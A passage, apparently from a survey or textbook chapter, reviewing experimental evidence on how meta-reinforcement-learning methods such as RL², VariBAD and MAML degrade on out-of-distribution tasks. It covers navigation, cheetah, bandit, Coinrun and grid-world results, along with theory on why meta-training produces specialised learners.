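The methods were RL², MAML and VariBAD. VariBAD is a recurrent learner with two parts. One learns to predict how the environment behaves and summarises what it has inferred about the task, and the other uses that summary to choose actions. Xiong and colleagues tested RL² and VariBAD both in their normal form, with fixed weights, and with gradient updates to all their weights on the new task. The table gives the average consistency score over all the out-of-distribution pairs in each group.

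| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah velocity | Velocity to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

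### Worse than an untrained network

A score of −0.49 means that, after adapting, RL² did worse than a network with random weights. The shortfall was about half the improvement that training from scratch would have brought.

Rough geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent trained on the left side ignores its rewards and always goes to the middle of that side and stays there. It is then 2 units from a goal directly opposite and about 1.4 units from a goal in the middle of the top or bottom. An untrained network that hovers near the centre is about 1 unit from each of these goals. If we ignore travel time and assume that an agent trained from scratch reaches the goal, the first agent scores −1 on the opposite side and about −0.4 on each neighbouring side, for an average of about −0.6. An agent that used its rewards to find the point on its own side nearest to the goal would average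 about zero. RL²'s measured score is closer to that of the agent that ignores its rewards, although an average over many pairs could reflect a mixture of behaviours.

Xiong and colleagues plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent in sparse navigation. After training on goals to the left, the agent followed a fixed path to the left even when the goals were on the right, and did not explore anywhere else.

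The sparse reward makes RL²'s failure on sparse navigation look milder, at 0.05. An agent that never finds the goal gets no reward, and an untrained network gets almost none. Going the wrong way is therefore no worse than standing still, and even a complete failure scores about zero. Ranking the task groups by the fixed-weight scores alone therefore makes little sense.

Averages can also hide partial success. On cheetah velocity, the fixed-weight learners partly solved the tasks with target speeds slightly outside the training range. Since RL² still averaged 0.00 over all 30 pairs, it must have scored below zero on some of the others.

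### Loss grows with distance

The theory in the previous section does not distinguish between slightly and completely unfamiliar tasks, but in the experiments, agents generally did worse on tasks less like those they had trained on. Navigation agents generally scored lower on the side opposite their training side than on a neighbouring side, and cheetahs generally did better at speeds close to their training speeds than at more distant ones.

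For the methods that updated their weights, Xiong and colleagues found a rule of thumb for when meta-training helps on cheetah velocity. If *a* is the middle of the training range and *b* the middle of the test range, the meta-trained agent tended to learn faster than one starting from random weights when |*b* − *a*| < |*b*|. In effect, the rule assumes that an untrained cheetah runs at speed 0 and that the agent starting closer to the target speed learns faster. Training on speeds from 1 to 2 should therefore help on speeds from 2 to 3, since 1 is less than 2.5. For speeds from −1 to 0, random weights should be the better starting point, since 2 is more than 0.5.

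Cheetahs trained to run at a set speed in one direction were an exception. With weight updates, they learned quite well to run as far as possible in the opposite direction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cheetahs had learned how to run, which is useful in either direction. Transfer between bodies worked much better from ant to cheetah than from cheetah to ant. They think this is probably because an agent moving from cheetah to ant has to deal with extra inputs and outputs.

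### What happens when the weights can change again

Weight updates raised RL²'s score in every group of tasks, most of all in navigation, where it rose from −0.49 to 0.52. The agent still began each episode with a fresh hidden state, but gradient descent adjusted the whole network after the episode. VariBAD with updates roughly matched MAML on three of the five groups and beat it on sparse navigation. Much of the loss with fixed weights therefore came from relying on the hidden state for all the learning. The failures do not mean that meta-training had left the networks unable to learn the new tasks.

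Meta-training still slowed learning in most of the out-of-distribution navigation tasks. RL² and VariBAD had consistency rates below 1 there even with weight updates, so a network with random weights would have reached its best performance sooner. RL² also scored well below 1 in every group.

Sparse navigation was hard for a different reason. MAML's weights were free to change, but it scored 0.00 because it searched only a small area in the direction of its training goals. It never received a reward, so its gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation. Its consistency rates on this task were still very high, because it reached its best score, which was poor, almost at once. VariBAD sometimes found the goal. Xiong and colleagues think this is because other parts of the network, such as the part that predicts the environment, keep changing even when all the rewards are zero, and these changes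 happen to push the agent into new behaviour. This depends on luck and did not reliably lead the agent to the right side.

When Xiong and colleagues updated VariBAD's weights on tasks from the training distribution, its performance sometimes dipped, especially in sparse navigation, so someone also has to decide when to use the updates. They leave open how an agent might detect that a task is out of distribution and choose its method of adaptation to suit.

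In a second experiment, they continued meta-training on many tasks from the new distribution and then tested the agents on further tasks from it. Their example is a self-driving car that can already adapt to different cities in one country and now has to do the same in another. They compared each agent with one meta-trained on the new distribution from scratch. RL² scored 0.84, 0.71, 0.98, 1.04 and 0.35 on the five groups, in the same order as in the table. VariBAD did at least as well on every group, while MAML scored between 0.59 and 0.80 on four groups and −0.02 on sparse navigation. The researchers suggest that recurrent learners may do better in this setting because a variety of tasks gives the network practice at telling tasks apart, whereas updates on a single task can make it overfit to that task.

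The learners had trained on the new tasks before the test, so those tasks were no longer out of distribution. The high scores therefore show that an old learner can become a good learner for new tasks, but not that it can adapt to them without further training. The old training also did not always save time. In navigation, no method learned the new distribution faster than it would have from scratch.

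### How far to trust these numbers

RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights had only a few episodes on each new task, as designed, whereas MAML and the versions with weight updates had 2 million frames (20,000 episodes) in navigation and up to 10 million frames for the change of body. We therefore can't infer from the gap between −0.49 and 0.80 how RL² and MAML would compare after equal experience. The experiment also didn't test whether a fixed-weight learner would improve over thousands of episodes, though an agent that has settled on the wrong side of the circle is unlikely to.

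Each score is also relative to the method's own baseline, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher return. If RL² trained from scratch does badly on a task, a meta-trained RL² agent can get a high score with a low return. Xiong and colleagues chose relative scores because the methods have different components, which would also affect raw returns.

The tasks were small, and each result averaged only three runs. Meta-training was sometimes unstable, particularly for RL², so the researchers used the version of each network with the highest returns during meta-training rather than the last one. The difference between 0.00 and 0.05 is probably meaningless. The improvement from weight updates is much more convincing because it appeared in all five groups and for both recurrent methods.

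### Smaller losses on bandits

Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on five families of two-armed bandits and tested each network on all five, with 100 pulls per lifetime. The arms' payout rates were independent in one family and summed to 1 in the other four. The rates were always 0.1 and 0.9 in the "easy" family, 0.25 and 0.75 in the "medium" one, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the "hard" one, with the better arm chosen at random. In the last of these four, the first arm's rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

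Networks trained on easy or medium bandits did about as well on hard ones as networks trained on hard ones, or slightly better. They also did well on the much broader family that allowed any pair of linked rates. Networks trained only on hard bandits transferred relatively poorly to the other linked families. Training on any of the linked families hurt performance on independent arms.

The ideal learner from the previous section explains most of this pattern. It keeps a single count of the evidence and pulls whichever arm the count favours. In any linked bandit, the payout rates affect how confident the learner should be, but not which arm it should pull. The same policy is therefore optimal for all four linked families, and a network that had learned it perfectly on easy bandits would lose nothing on hard ones.

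By the same reasoning, the poor transfer from hard bandits must reflect imperfect training. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks trained on hard bandits may have become more specialized to their training tasks because those tasks were difficult. When one arm gives a reward 40% of the time and the other 60%, a network gets only weak evidence about which choices were good.

Independent arms require a different policy from linked arms. In half of the tasks with independent arms, on average, both arms give a reward more than half the time or both do so less than half the time. In these tasks, the ideal learner for linked arms can settle on the worse arm or keep switching between the two. Independent arms are therefore a better test of what a recurrent learner loses when its learning strategy no longer fits, and the networks did lose performance on them.

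Kirsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with three meta-training runs and 100 test runs, and obtained similar average performance. They trained their recurrent network with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards the better ones, whereas Wang and colleagues used a policy-gradient method. The pattern therefore does not seem to depend on the outer training algorithm. Wang and colleagues also reported only the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings for each combination, so their results reflect the performance of well-tuned networks rather than typical ones.

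### Moving the goal a little further away

A robot trained to find goals within a certain distance may face a goal just beyond that distance. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested such shifts in small steps. Their method, DiAMetR, meta-trains several recurrent learners, each on the hardest task distributions that an adversary can find within a set distance of the original distribution. At test time, it uses Thompson sampling to try these learners on the new tasks and gradually settle on the one that gets the most reward.

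In one experiment, an ant trained on goals up to 0.5 units from its starting point was tested on goals in successive rings, from 0.5–0.55 units away out to 0.65–0.7. In other experiments, a robot arm had to push a block up to twice as far as in training, and a simple robot had to steer through winds up to 1.8 times as strong. The researchers compared DiAMetR with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a relative of VariBAD that encourages more exploration during meta-training. All four performed worse as the tasks moved further from the training range, but DiAMetR declined much more slowly. HyperX's extra exploration did not prevent its decline, because its meta-training still optimized only performance on the training tasks.

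Ajay and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the search problem. An agent tries out places until it finds the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If the agent's search ends at place *g* with probability π(*g*), its regret is proportional to 1/π(*g*). To minimise average regret over the training distribution *q*, the agent should search so that

$$\pi(g) \propto \sqrt{q(g)}.$$

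A place that is 100 times less likely to hold the goal should get a tenth as many visits. In this model, a search that is optimal for training never visits a place that didn't hold the goal in training, even one step outside the training range, so the regret there is infinite. A real network doesn't search this precisely, which may be why the measured performance declined gradually instead of collapsing at the boundary.

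The recurrent learners also struggled when distant goals were rare in training rather than absent. In a second version of the ant experiment, the training distances followed an exponential distribution. About 8% of training goals were more than 0.5 units away, and just under 1% were in the outermost ring. An ideal Bayesian learner can eventually adapt to any task its prior does not rule out, but these agents had only two episodes per lifetime. DiAMetR again outperformed them. Its lead shrank when the reward at every step depended on the ant's distance from the goal, which suggests that a good part of the loss came from failing to find the goal.

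Ajay and colleagues gave RL², VariBAD and HyperX 250 lifetimes of further training on the new tasks, to match the experience that DiAMetR used to choose among its learners. The three learners' performance hardly changed. Recurrent learners can recover through further training, as Xiong and colleagues found when continued meta-training produced large gains, but 250 lifetimes were far too few in these experiments. For the ant, 250 lifetimes come to 100,000 steps, while the agents of Xiong and colleagues had between 5 and 20 million frames. Ajay and colleagues had used 37,500 lifetimes for meta-training itself.

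### Which changes do the most damage

The table lists these shifts from the smallest change to the largest from the learner's point of view. The numbers are consistency scores, which for navigation are averaged over neighbouring and opposite sides.

| Change | Example | RL², fixed weights | RL², further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | Easy to hard linked bandits | Little or no loss | Not tested |
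| Extended range | Goals slightly further away | Loss grows with distance | Little gain after 250 lifetimes |
| Different or opposite direction | Navigation | −0.49 | 0.52 |
| New reward structure | Set speed to greatest distance | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| New body | Cheetah to ant and back | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The scores only partly follow this order. With fixed weights, the change of direction lowered scores the most, even though the agent's body and the form of the reward stayed the same. The agent could still move, but it moved away from the goal. An agent in an unfamiliar body may not get anywhere, in which case it scores about as badly as an untrained network. A new reward structure lowered scores less than either of these changes, perhaps because a cheetah that runs at a set speed in the right direction already covers some distance. With further training, the new body became the hardest change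 to overcome.

How much a task has changed also depends on the learner. Kirsch and colleagues trained a recurrent network on three standard control problems, including CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They then shuffled which input carried each observation and which output produced each action. The physics and the goal stayed the same, but the network failed because it had learned what each input and output meant during meta-training and could not relearn it. The shuffled problem is no harder than the original for a randomly initialised network trained by an ordinary hand-designed algorithm.

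## Do gradient-based and hand-designed learners degrade more gracefully?

An ordinary RL algorithm can cope with shuffled inputs because it starts with no assumptions about them. MAML's initial weights encode assumptions, but gradient descent can change those weights on the new task. For these reasons, researchers often claim that gradient-based and hand-designed learners degrade more gracefully than recurrent ones. The evidence supports this when the learner gets a lot of experience of the new task and a reward that indicates how to improve. The claim is doubtful when the learner has only a few episodes, because RL² has beaten MAML on unfamiliar tasks in that setting and a gradient step sometimes makes a policy worse.

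The disagreement is partly about what "graceful" means. It could mean that returns fall slowly as tasks become less familiar, or that the learner keeps improving with experience however unfamiliar the task is. MAML is much better at improving with experience on unfamiliar tasks than at avoiding the drop in returns.

### MAML can represent almost any learning procedure

One might suspect that MAML generalises better simply because it is a more limited learner, with less room to specialise. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, showed that this is not the reason. They considered supervised learning, in which the learner receives *K* examples, each an input *x*<sub>k</sub> with its correct label *y*<sub>k</sub>, and has to predict the label of a new input *x*\*. After one gradient step, MAML predicts

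$$\hat{y}^* = f\Big(x^*;\; \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(y_k, f(x_k;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

where *f* is the network, θ its meta-learned initial weights, ℓ the loss and α the step size. Take any continuous function of the examples and the new input that ignores the order of the examples. The theorem is that some sufficiently deep network, with suitable initial weights, makes this prediction as close to that function as one likes, for inputs and labels within a bounded range. The network can be an ordinary one built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise.

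There are some conditions:

- The gradient of the loss has to contain enough information to work out the label. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two standard losses, meet this condition. Absolute error and hinge loss do not, because their gradients take only a few distinct values.
- With continuous labels and squared error, no two examples may have the same input.
- The network needs a few extra parameters attached to its input, which the gradient step also updates. The proof also assumes a step size small enough to ignore terms in α².

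A recurrent network can represent any of these functions too, so capacity can't explain a difference in how the two kinds of learner extrapolate. The explanation has to be inductive bias, meaning which of the many procedures that fit the training tasks meta-training tends to find. (Recurrent networks do have one extra freedom, which is that they can use the order of the data. That helps when a task changes over time, as in the drifting bandits of Wang and colleagues.)

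If anything, the theorem counts against a guarantee of graceful degradation, because initial weights that can encode any learning procedure can also encode one that works only on the training tasks. Finn and Levine point out that their construction works even if the gradient points in the wrong direction. In support of MAML, they argue that the gradient usually points in a useful direction in practice, so a much simpler network is enough. A recurrent network, by contrast, has to learn from the training tasks to reduce its errors at all.

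This flexibility requires a deep network. Finn and Levine tested MAML on fitting cubic polynomials, keeping the number of parameters at about 40,000 and varying the number of hidden layers from one to five. MAML did better with more layers, although a network that was given the coefficients needed only one.

### Curves and characters outside the training range

Finn and Levine compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet to see which procedures the learners find. SNAIL, a black-box learner, reads the examples as a sequence, using convolutions and attention. MetaNet uses one network to produce weights for another. Finn and Levine call both SNAIL and MetaNet recurrent meta-learners.

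In one set of tasks, the learner saw five points on a sine curve and had to predict the rest of it. The training curves had amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π. The test curves had amplitudes from 5 to 10 or phases from π to 2π. In another set, the learner saw one example of each of five handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and had to classify new examples. For the test, the researchers sheared or scaled the characters by varying amounts. In both sets, all three methods performed similarly on the training distributions, but MAML did clearly better outside them.

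The sine curves suggest why. Adding π to the phase turns a curve upside down, so every curve with an extended phase is an upside-down training curve. A learner that has learned to recognise training curves may have no response to these. But with squared error, the gradient depends on the difference between label and prediction. If the labels change sign or double in size, the errors change with them, and the gradient step moves the predictions in roughly the right direction even if the learner was not trained on such curves.

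Finn and Levine had trained MAML to adapt in five gradient steps, but on the sine curves it kept improving with more, especially on out-of-distribution tasks. On Omniglot, taking 100 steps did not reduce MAML's accuracy on new examples, whereas a randomly initialised network trained on the same 20 examples overfitted badly. The extra steps reused the same data, so they required more computation but no more experience.

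The Omniglot and sine experiments use supervised learning, where every example comes with its correct answer, so the gradient measures the error directly and the learner doesn't have to explore. In RL, MAML normally has to collect new episodes for each update. The supervised results are good evidence about inductive bias, but they provide little evidence of how well MAML adapts when it has to find the reward first.

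### Adding a hand-designed part to a recurrent learner

MAML and SNAIL differ in many ways at once. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, isolated the effect of a hand-designed component by adding one to a learned algorithm. Their baseline was RL² with a transformer as its network, and RL³ is the same learner with additional inputs. As the agent acts, a hand-written routine uses its experience of the current task to estimate the transition probabilities *T̂* and the average rewards *R̂*. It then repeatedly applies

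$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

to estimate the long-run value of each action *a* in each state *s*. The network receives the values for its current state, together with the number of times it has tried each action there. The routine starts afresh on every new task.

These estimates come only from the current task, so the training distribution can't bias them directly. They also become more accurate with experience, and eventually the agent could ignore its history and take whichever action has the highest estimated value. However, the network learns during meta-training how much to rely on the estimates, and what it learns may not suit an unfamiliar task.

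RL² and RL³ performed similarly on bandits. With five arms, reward rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 500 pulls, RL² earned 392.1 and RL³ earned 393.2. On shifted bandits, whose rates came from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, RL² earned 430.2 and RL³ earned 434.9, each with a standard error of 2.8. If these two scores were independent, the difference of 4.7 would be only about 1.2 times its own standard error, but testing both learners on the same 1,000 bandits makes the comparison more precise. Bhatia and colleagues treat the bandits mainly as a check that RL³'s extra inputs do no harm.

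On small random MDPs with lifetimes of up to 500 steps, RL² and RL³ performed about equally on the training distribution, and RL³ did slightly better on the shifted distribution. Over longer lifetimes, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, and the gap became large.

But this gap also appeared on the training distribution, so RL² seems to have had trouble learning to use long histories even on familiar tasks. The shifts were also mild by the definition of an out-of-distribution task used so far. In training, all combinations of payout rates were equally likely, and so were all sets of transition probabilities. The shifted tests made some of these tasks more common, such as MDPs where an action nearly always leads to the same state, but introduced hardly any that training could not have produced.

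The grid-world tests were more demanding. The agent started in the centre of a 13 × 13 grid and had 350 steps to find the goal and learn a good route to it, over as many episodes as it could fit in. Bhatia and colleagues changed one feature at a time.

| Variant | Training grids | Test grids |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 20% chance of slipping sideways on ordinary tiles | No slipping on ordinary tiles |
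| Dense | Obstacles 3 tiles long | Obstacles 4 tiles long |
| Watery | 5 wet patches, where the agent always slips | 8 wet patches |
| Dangerous | 2 fatal tiles | 4 fatal tiles |
| Corner | Goal at least 8 moves from the centre | Goal 12 moves away, in a corner |

Corner goals could occur in training, since the corners are 4 of the 60 positions at least 8 moves from the centre. The other changes mostly gave grids that training could not produce. RL³ clearly beat RL² on all five variants, but it had also beaten it on the training grids, so the change in each learner's score is a better measure of how gracefully it degrades. Both lost about the same number of points on the watery grids, so the hand-designed routine did not reduce the loss there. Both improved on the deterministic grids, where RL³ gained 80% more points than RL², probably because value estimates become accurate faster when actions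 have predictable results.

The routine did not need to be very accurate. A coarser version, which treated pairs of neighbouring tiles as a single state, achieved about 90% of full RL³'s score on the standard and deterministic grids, roughly matched it on most of the others, and beat it on the corner grids. The full routine roughly doubled the computation per lifetime, while the coarser one added only 10%.

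### MAML also depends on its training tasks

MAML adapts by gradient descent, but it still depends on the distribution of tasks it was trained on. Mehta and colleagues used a standard navigation problem in which a point must move to a goal on a plane and is rewarded based on its distance from the goal. They kept the usual settings and changed only the square from which they drew the training goals. They then gave each agent a single gradient step and tested it on goals with coordinates between −2 and 2.

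| Range of training coordinates | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (standard) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

Agents trained on the standard square generalised reasonably well beyond it, but even small changes to the square ruined performance. An agent trained on the whole test range failed on much of that range. These are partly failures of training rather than extrapolation, because several agents never learned their own training tasks. Mehta and colleagues tested the final policy after 200 rounds of meta-training. The usual practice of reporting the best policy over 500 rounds hides some of the instability.

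Results were equally odd for a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction. On a target of 30 degrees, agents trained on the full circle of directions scored an average of 64.7. Agents trained only on directions between 300 and 360 degrees scored 95.2, although 30 degrees was outside their training range. Agents trained on directions from 0 to 180 degrees scored 221.4 on the same target, but agents trained on the opposite half scored only 80.5 on the mirror-image target of 330 degrees. The spread across the five runs was large, at about 92 around the score of 221.4, so the individual numbers mean little. But on this task MAML's performance clearly did not depend in any simple way on whether the target direction was within the training range.

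Mehta and colleagues tried to choose better training tasks automatically. They trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour before adaptation from its behaviour afterwards, and gave the agent more of the tasks on which this network succeeded. In the simple navigation problem, MAML became more stable and did better inside and outside the training range. The chosen tasks made little difference when an ant-like robot had to navigate.

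### When adaptation makes things worse

A learner that degrades gracefully should at least not get worse when it adapts. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Deleu and Bengio, 2018) compared MAML's returns before and after its gradient step. The agents, a half-cheetah and an ant, had to run at a target speed and adapted from about 20 episodes. The step helped on average, but it clearly reduced returns for the cheetah at target speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 and for the ant at 0.6 to 1.6, even though these speeds were within the training range.

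Adaptation lowered the return on the tasks where the initial policy already performed best. MAML's objective counts only the return after adaptation, averaged over tasks, so meta-training doesn't penalise a policy that starts well at some speeds and then gets worse. Deleu and Bengio proposed requiring adaptation to improve the return on most tasks with high probability, but in early experiments this constraint did not reduce the problem much.

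Mehta and colleagues were more concerned about the tasks with poor returns. Humanoid agents that did well on a direction before the gradient step continued to do well after it, but those that did badly often stagnated or got worse. This is the opposite of what one wants from a learner on an unfamiliar task, and choosing the training tasks automatically did not prevent it.

More encouragingly, Deleu and Bengio also found that as target speeds moved further outside the training range, the gradient step kept improving their agents' returns by about the same amount. Returns still fell because the step started from a worse policy, and a single step was not enough to make up the difference.

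### RL² against MAML on unfamiliar speeds

The clearest result against the claim is in Luckeciano Melo's *Transformers Are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), which introduced TrMRL, a transformer-based recurrent learner. Melo compared TrMRL with RL², VariBAD and MAML on half-cheetah tasks with target speeds outside the training range. Hoppmann and Scholz's survey gives approximate values for the plotted returns. RL² scored about −150 almost from the start, TrMRL about −100, and VariBAD between −100 and −300. The survey puts MAML at −500 in one passage and at no better than −400 in another.

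On familiar speeds, Hoppmann and Scholz report a reward of about −150 for MAML and about −25 for the recurrent learners. On unfamiliar speeds, MAML lost a further 250 to 350 points, while RL² lost about 125. The reward is a penalty for missing the target speed, so its maximum is zero. The decline can also be measured proportionally, and by that measure MAML degraded more gently, since its penalty grew only about threefold while RL²'s grew sixfold. But MAML still missed the target speed by a wide margin, so its smaller proportional decline doesn't make it much use.

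Hoppmann and Scholz think RL² probably did well because it adapts quickly from little data, but conclude that the published figures are not enough to establish why. RL²'s success is surprising because Xiong and colleagues reported scores of 0.99 for MAML and 0.00 for RL² with fixed weights on out-of-distribution cheetah speeds.

### Does the amount of experience explain the conflict?

Xiong and colleagues let MAML adapt over millions of frames, while Melo compared adaptation over a few episodes. Both results could be right if recurrent learners do nearly all their learning in the first few episodes and gradient-based learners improve slowly but for much longer.

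This explanation holds only if extra time does not help a recurrent learner much, which Xiong and colleagues did not test. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave every learner the same 2 million steps. Their agents played Coinrun, a video game with automatically generated levels in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then faced 20 new ones. RL², with fixed weights, did not improve on the new levels at all, but two agents that continued training by gradient descent did. One started from weights meta-trained by Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that repeatedly moves the initial weights towards those reached after a few gradient steps on one task. The other started from weights produced by ordinary training on all the training levels together.

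RL²'s failure here is understandable, because meta-training had prepared its memory for a handful of attempts at a level, not millions of steps. The new levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so RL² failed on unseen tasks from a familiar distribution. Still, the result suggests that RL²'s low scores in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues were not due only to stopping too early.

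| Comparison | Experience of the new task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finn and Levine, curves and characters | The same few labelled examples for all | MAML ahead of SNAIL and MetaNet |
| Melo, cheetah speeds | A few episodes | RL² ahead of MAML |
| Xiong and colleagues, cheetah speeds | A few episodes for RL², millions of frames for MAML | MAML far ahead |
| Mandi and colleagues, Coinrun | 2 million steps for all | Gradient-trained agents improved, RL² did not |

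The amount of experience could explain the results of the three RL comparisons. It can't explain the supervised comparison, where MAML performed better with only a few examples, but there each example included the right answer and MAML could take any number of gradient steps.

Test A from the bandit example earlier shows how slow gradient learning can be after a bad start. One arm pays 60% of the time and the other 90%. Suppose a policy pulls the better arm with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−ℓ</sup>), where ℓ is a single adjustable weight. The expected payout is 0.6 + 0.3*p*, and its gradient with respect to ℓ is

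$$0.3\,p\,(1-p).$$

The gradient is tiny when *p* is close to 0, which is when the policy most needs to change. With a step size of 1 and the exact gradient, a policy that starts at *p* = 0.1 needs about 44 steps to reach *p* = 0.5. From *p* = 0.01 it needs about 360 steps, and from *p* = 0.001 about 3,400. An untrained policy that chooses at random starts at 0.5 and needs none. A real agent would also have to estimate the gradient from its own pulls, and at *p* = 0.001 most batches of 100 pulls would not include the better arm.

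A gradient learner eventually reaches the better arm from any of these starting points, and in that sense it is consistent. But if meta-training has left it very confident in the wrong arm, an experiment that stops after ten steps would show no learning. If *p* is effectively zero, or the agent never encounters a reward, the gradient vanishes and more time doesn't help, as with MAML in sparse navigation.

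Experience may not be the whole explanation. The cheetah averages of Xiong and colleagues include agents that trained on running forwards and then had to run backwards, a large change that would hurt a fixed-weight learner particularly badly. None of these studies followed both kinds of learner on the same out-of-distribution tasks from the first episode through several million frames, which would be needed to settle the question.

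### Ordinary pre-training works as well as meta-training

The agent with no meta-training did best in Coinrun. It first learned to play all the training levels with a single policy, then continued training on each new level with PPO. It learned faster than the Reptile agent and ended with a higher score. Ordinary pre-training therefore produced better initial weights here than meta-training, which is meant to find weights that adapt well.

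Mandi and colleagues repeated the comparison in RLBench, where the tasks differed more. A simulated robot arm learns everyday tasks from camera images and gets a reward only when it succeeds. They trained agents on ten tasks and tested them on an eleventh, and did this for five different test tasks. Ordinary pre-training followed by further training did as well as Reptile and clearly better than starting from scratch. They couldn't use RL² with the algorithms available to them, so they tested PEARL, which summarises its recent experience and feeds the summary to a policy with fixed weights. PEARL started at about the same level as the others and did not improve.

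They suggest that PEARL never needed to learn from experience during training, because the tasks looked so different that the agent could tell them apart from a single image and ignore its summary of past experience. This is memorisation overfitting, as in the maze with recognisable wallpaper. It also means we can conclude less from the comparison about recurrent learners in general, because bandits and tasks with unmarked goals do force a learner to use its experience.

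Atari games have even less in common. After training on up to ten games, the agents had 100,000 steps on each of five new ones. Reptile trained on ten games beat an untrained agent at Assault but did worse than it at Ms. Pacman and Beam Rider. Training from scratch with a standard hand-designed algorithm was competitive on all five games, and PEARL again failed to adapt.

In all three sets of tasks, the main advantage came from updating the weights on the new task. Xiong and colleagues found the same when they updated RL²'s weights. Meta-training the initial weights for that purpose added little or nothing, so these results support gradient descent at test time more than they support gradient-based meta-learning.

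### When the claim holds

Gradient-based learners do degrade more gracefully if their weights can keep changing, the agent has time for many updates, and its initial behaviour earns some useful reward. A simulated robot with ten million frames to learn a new gait meets these conditions if it gets a reward for every bit of progress. A real robot with ten attempts to find a hidden object probably does not, and a recurrent learner may be the better choice if the object is likely to be in a similar place to those in training. Even when there is time, ordinary pre-training is a better default than MAML because it is simpler and did at least as well in Mandi and colleagues' comparisons. Learned objectives also let the agent keep updating its weights, so in principle they have the same advantage.

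Hand-designed learners aren't meta-trained, so unfamiliarity doesn't make a task harder for them, but they also gain nothing from familiarity. Starting from scratch was a poor strategy in Coinrun and RLBench, where earlier tasks taught the agents something useful, but a reasonable one in Atari, where earlier tasks often didn't help.

A hand-designed algorithm still has to suit the task. The routine in RL³, for example, assumes a reward of zero for any action it has never tried. In the grid world, an ordinary step gives a reward of -1 and a fatal tile gives -100, so the routine overestimates untried actions.

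## Why does meta-training produce specialised learners?

People choose the assumptions of a learning algorithm they write by hand, whereas meta-training tends to build in any assumption that raises reward on the training tasks. The resulting specialisation comes partly from the tasks, partly from the structure of recurrent networks, and partly from the length of the lifetimes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others, and several also affect MAML.

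### Nothing to gain from learning

A learner gains nothing by discovering, within a task, a fact that held in every training task. Kirsch and colleagues' thought experiment, in which the first arm of every bandit is much better than the others, is an extreme case. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) ran an actual experiment on the same idea in *Learning Not to Learn*.

One arm of their bandit always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward μ changes from one lifetime to the next and follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. Single rewards scatter around μ with standard deviation σ<sub>l</sub>. When σ<sub>p</sub> is small, the safe arm is the better one in nearly every task. Suppose an agent tries the uncertain arm *n* times and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Over a lifetime of *T* pulls, it earns on average

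$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\mu \; P(\hat{\mu} > 0 \mid \mu)\big]$$

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trial pulls. The first term is the cost of trying the arm, and the second is the benefit of what the agent found out.

Even if a single pull of the uncertain arm revealed μ exactly, that pull would lose 1 unit of reward on average. With σ<sub>p</sub> = 2, knowing μ adds about 0.40 to the expected reward of each later pull, so the agent recovers the loss within three pulls. With σ<sub>p</sub> = 1 it takes 12 pulls, and with σ<sub>p</sub> = 0.5 it takes about 236. In the last case, an agent with a lifetime of 100 pulls should never try the uncertain arm, although that arm is better in about 2% of tasks.

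Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks on a grid of 400 combinations of σ<sub>p</sub> and σ<sub>l</sub>, and the networks explored as much as the theory predicted. On one side of a sharp boundary in the grid, they tried the uncertain arm and then settled on the better one. On the other side, they always pulled the safe arm, even in tests where it was the worse one. A network that learned ended up in one of two hidden states, depending on which arm was better, while a network that didn't learn always ended up in the same one. Because the researchers controlled the task distribution and behaviour changed as predicted, this is causal evidence, though from a very simple problem.

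Meta-training doesn't reward MAML for learning facts during adaptation that are the same in every training task either, since its initial weights can already favour the safe arm or the first arm. Further gradient steps can correct this preference, though perhaps slowly.

### One rule for every weight, or a different one for each unit

Kirsch and colleagues point out that an ordinary policy-gradient agent with random initial weights couldn't develop a preference for the first arm before receiving any rewards, because nothing in its learning rule distinguishes one arm from another. They trace this to a symmetry in backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network. For a layer with inputs *x*<sub>a</sub>, outputs *y*<sub>b</sub> and weights *w*<sub>ab</sub>, leaving out the nonlinear functions, the procedure is

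$$y_b = \sum_a x_a w_{ab}, \qquad \delta^{\text{in}}_a = \sum_b \delta_b w_{ab}, \qquad \Delta w_{ab} = -\alpha\, x_a\, \delta_b.$$

Here δ<sub>b</sub> is the error signal at output *b*, δ<sup>in</sup><sub>a</sub> is the signal passed back to the previous layer, and α is the step size. In a recurrent learner, the corresponding update is

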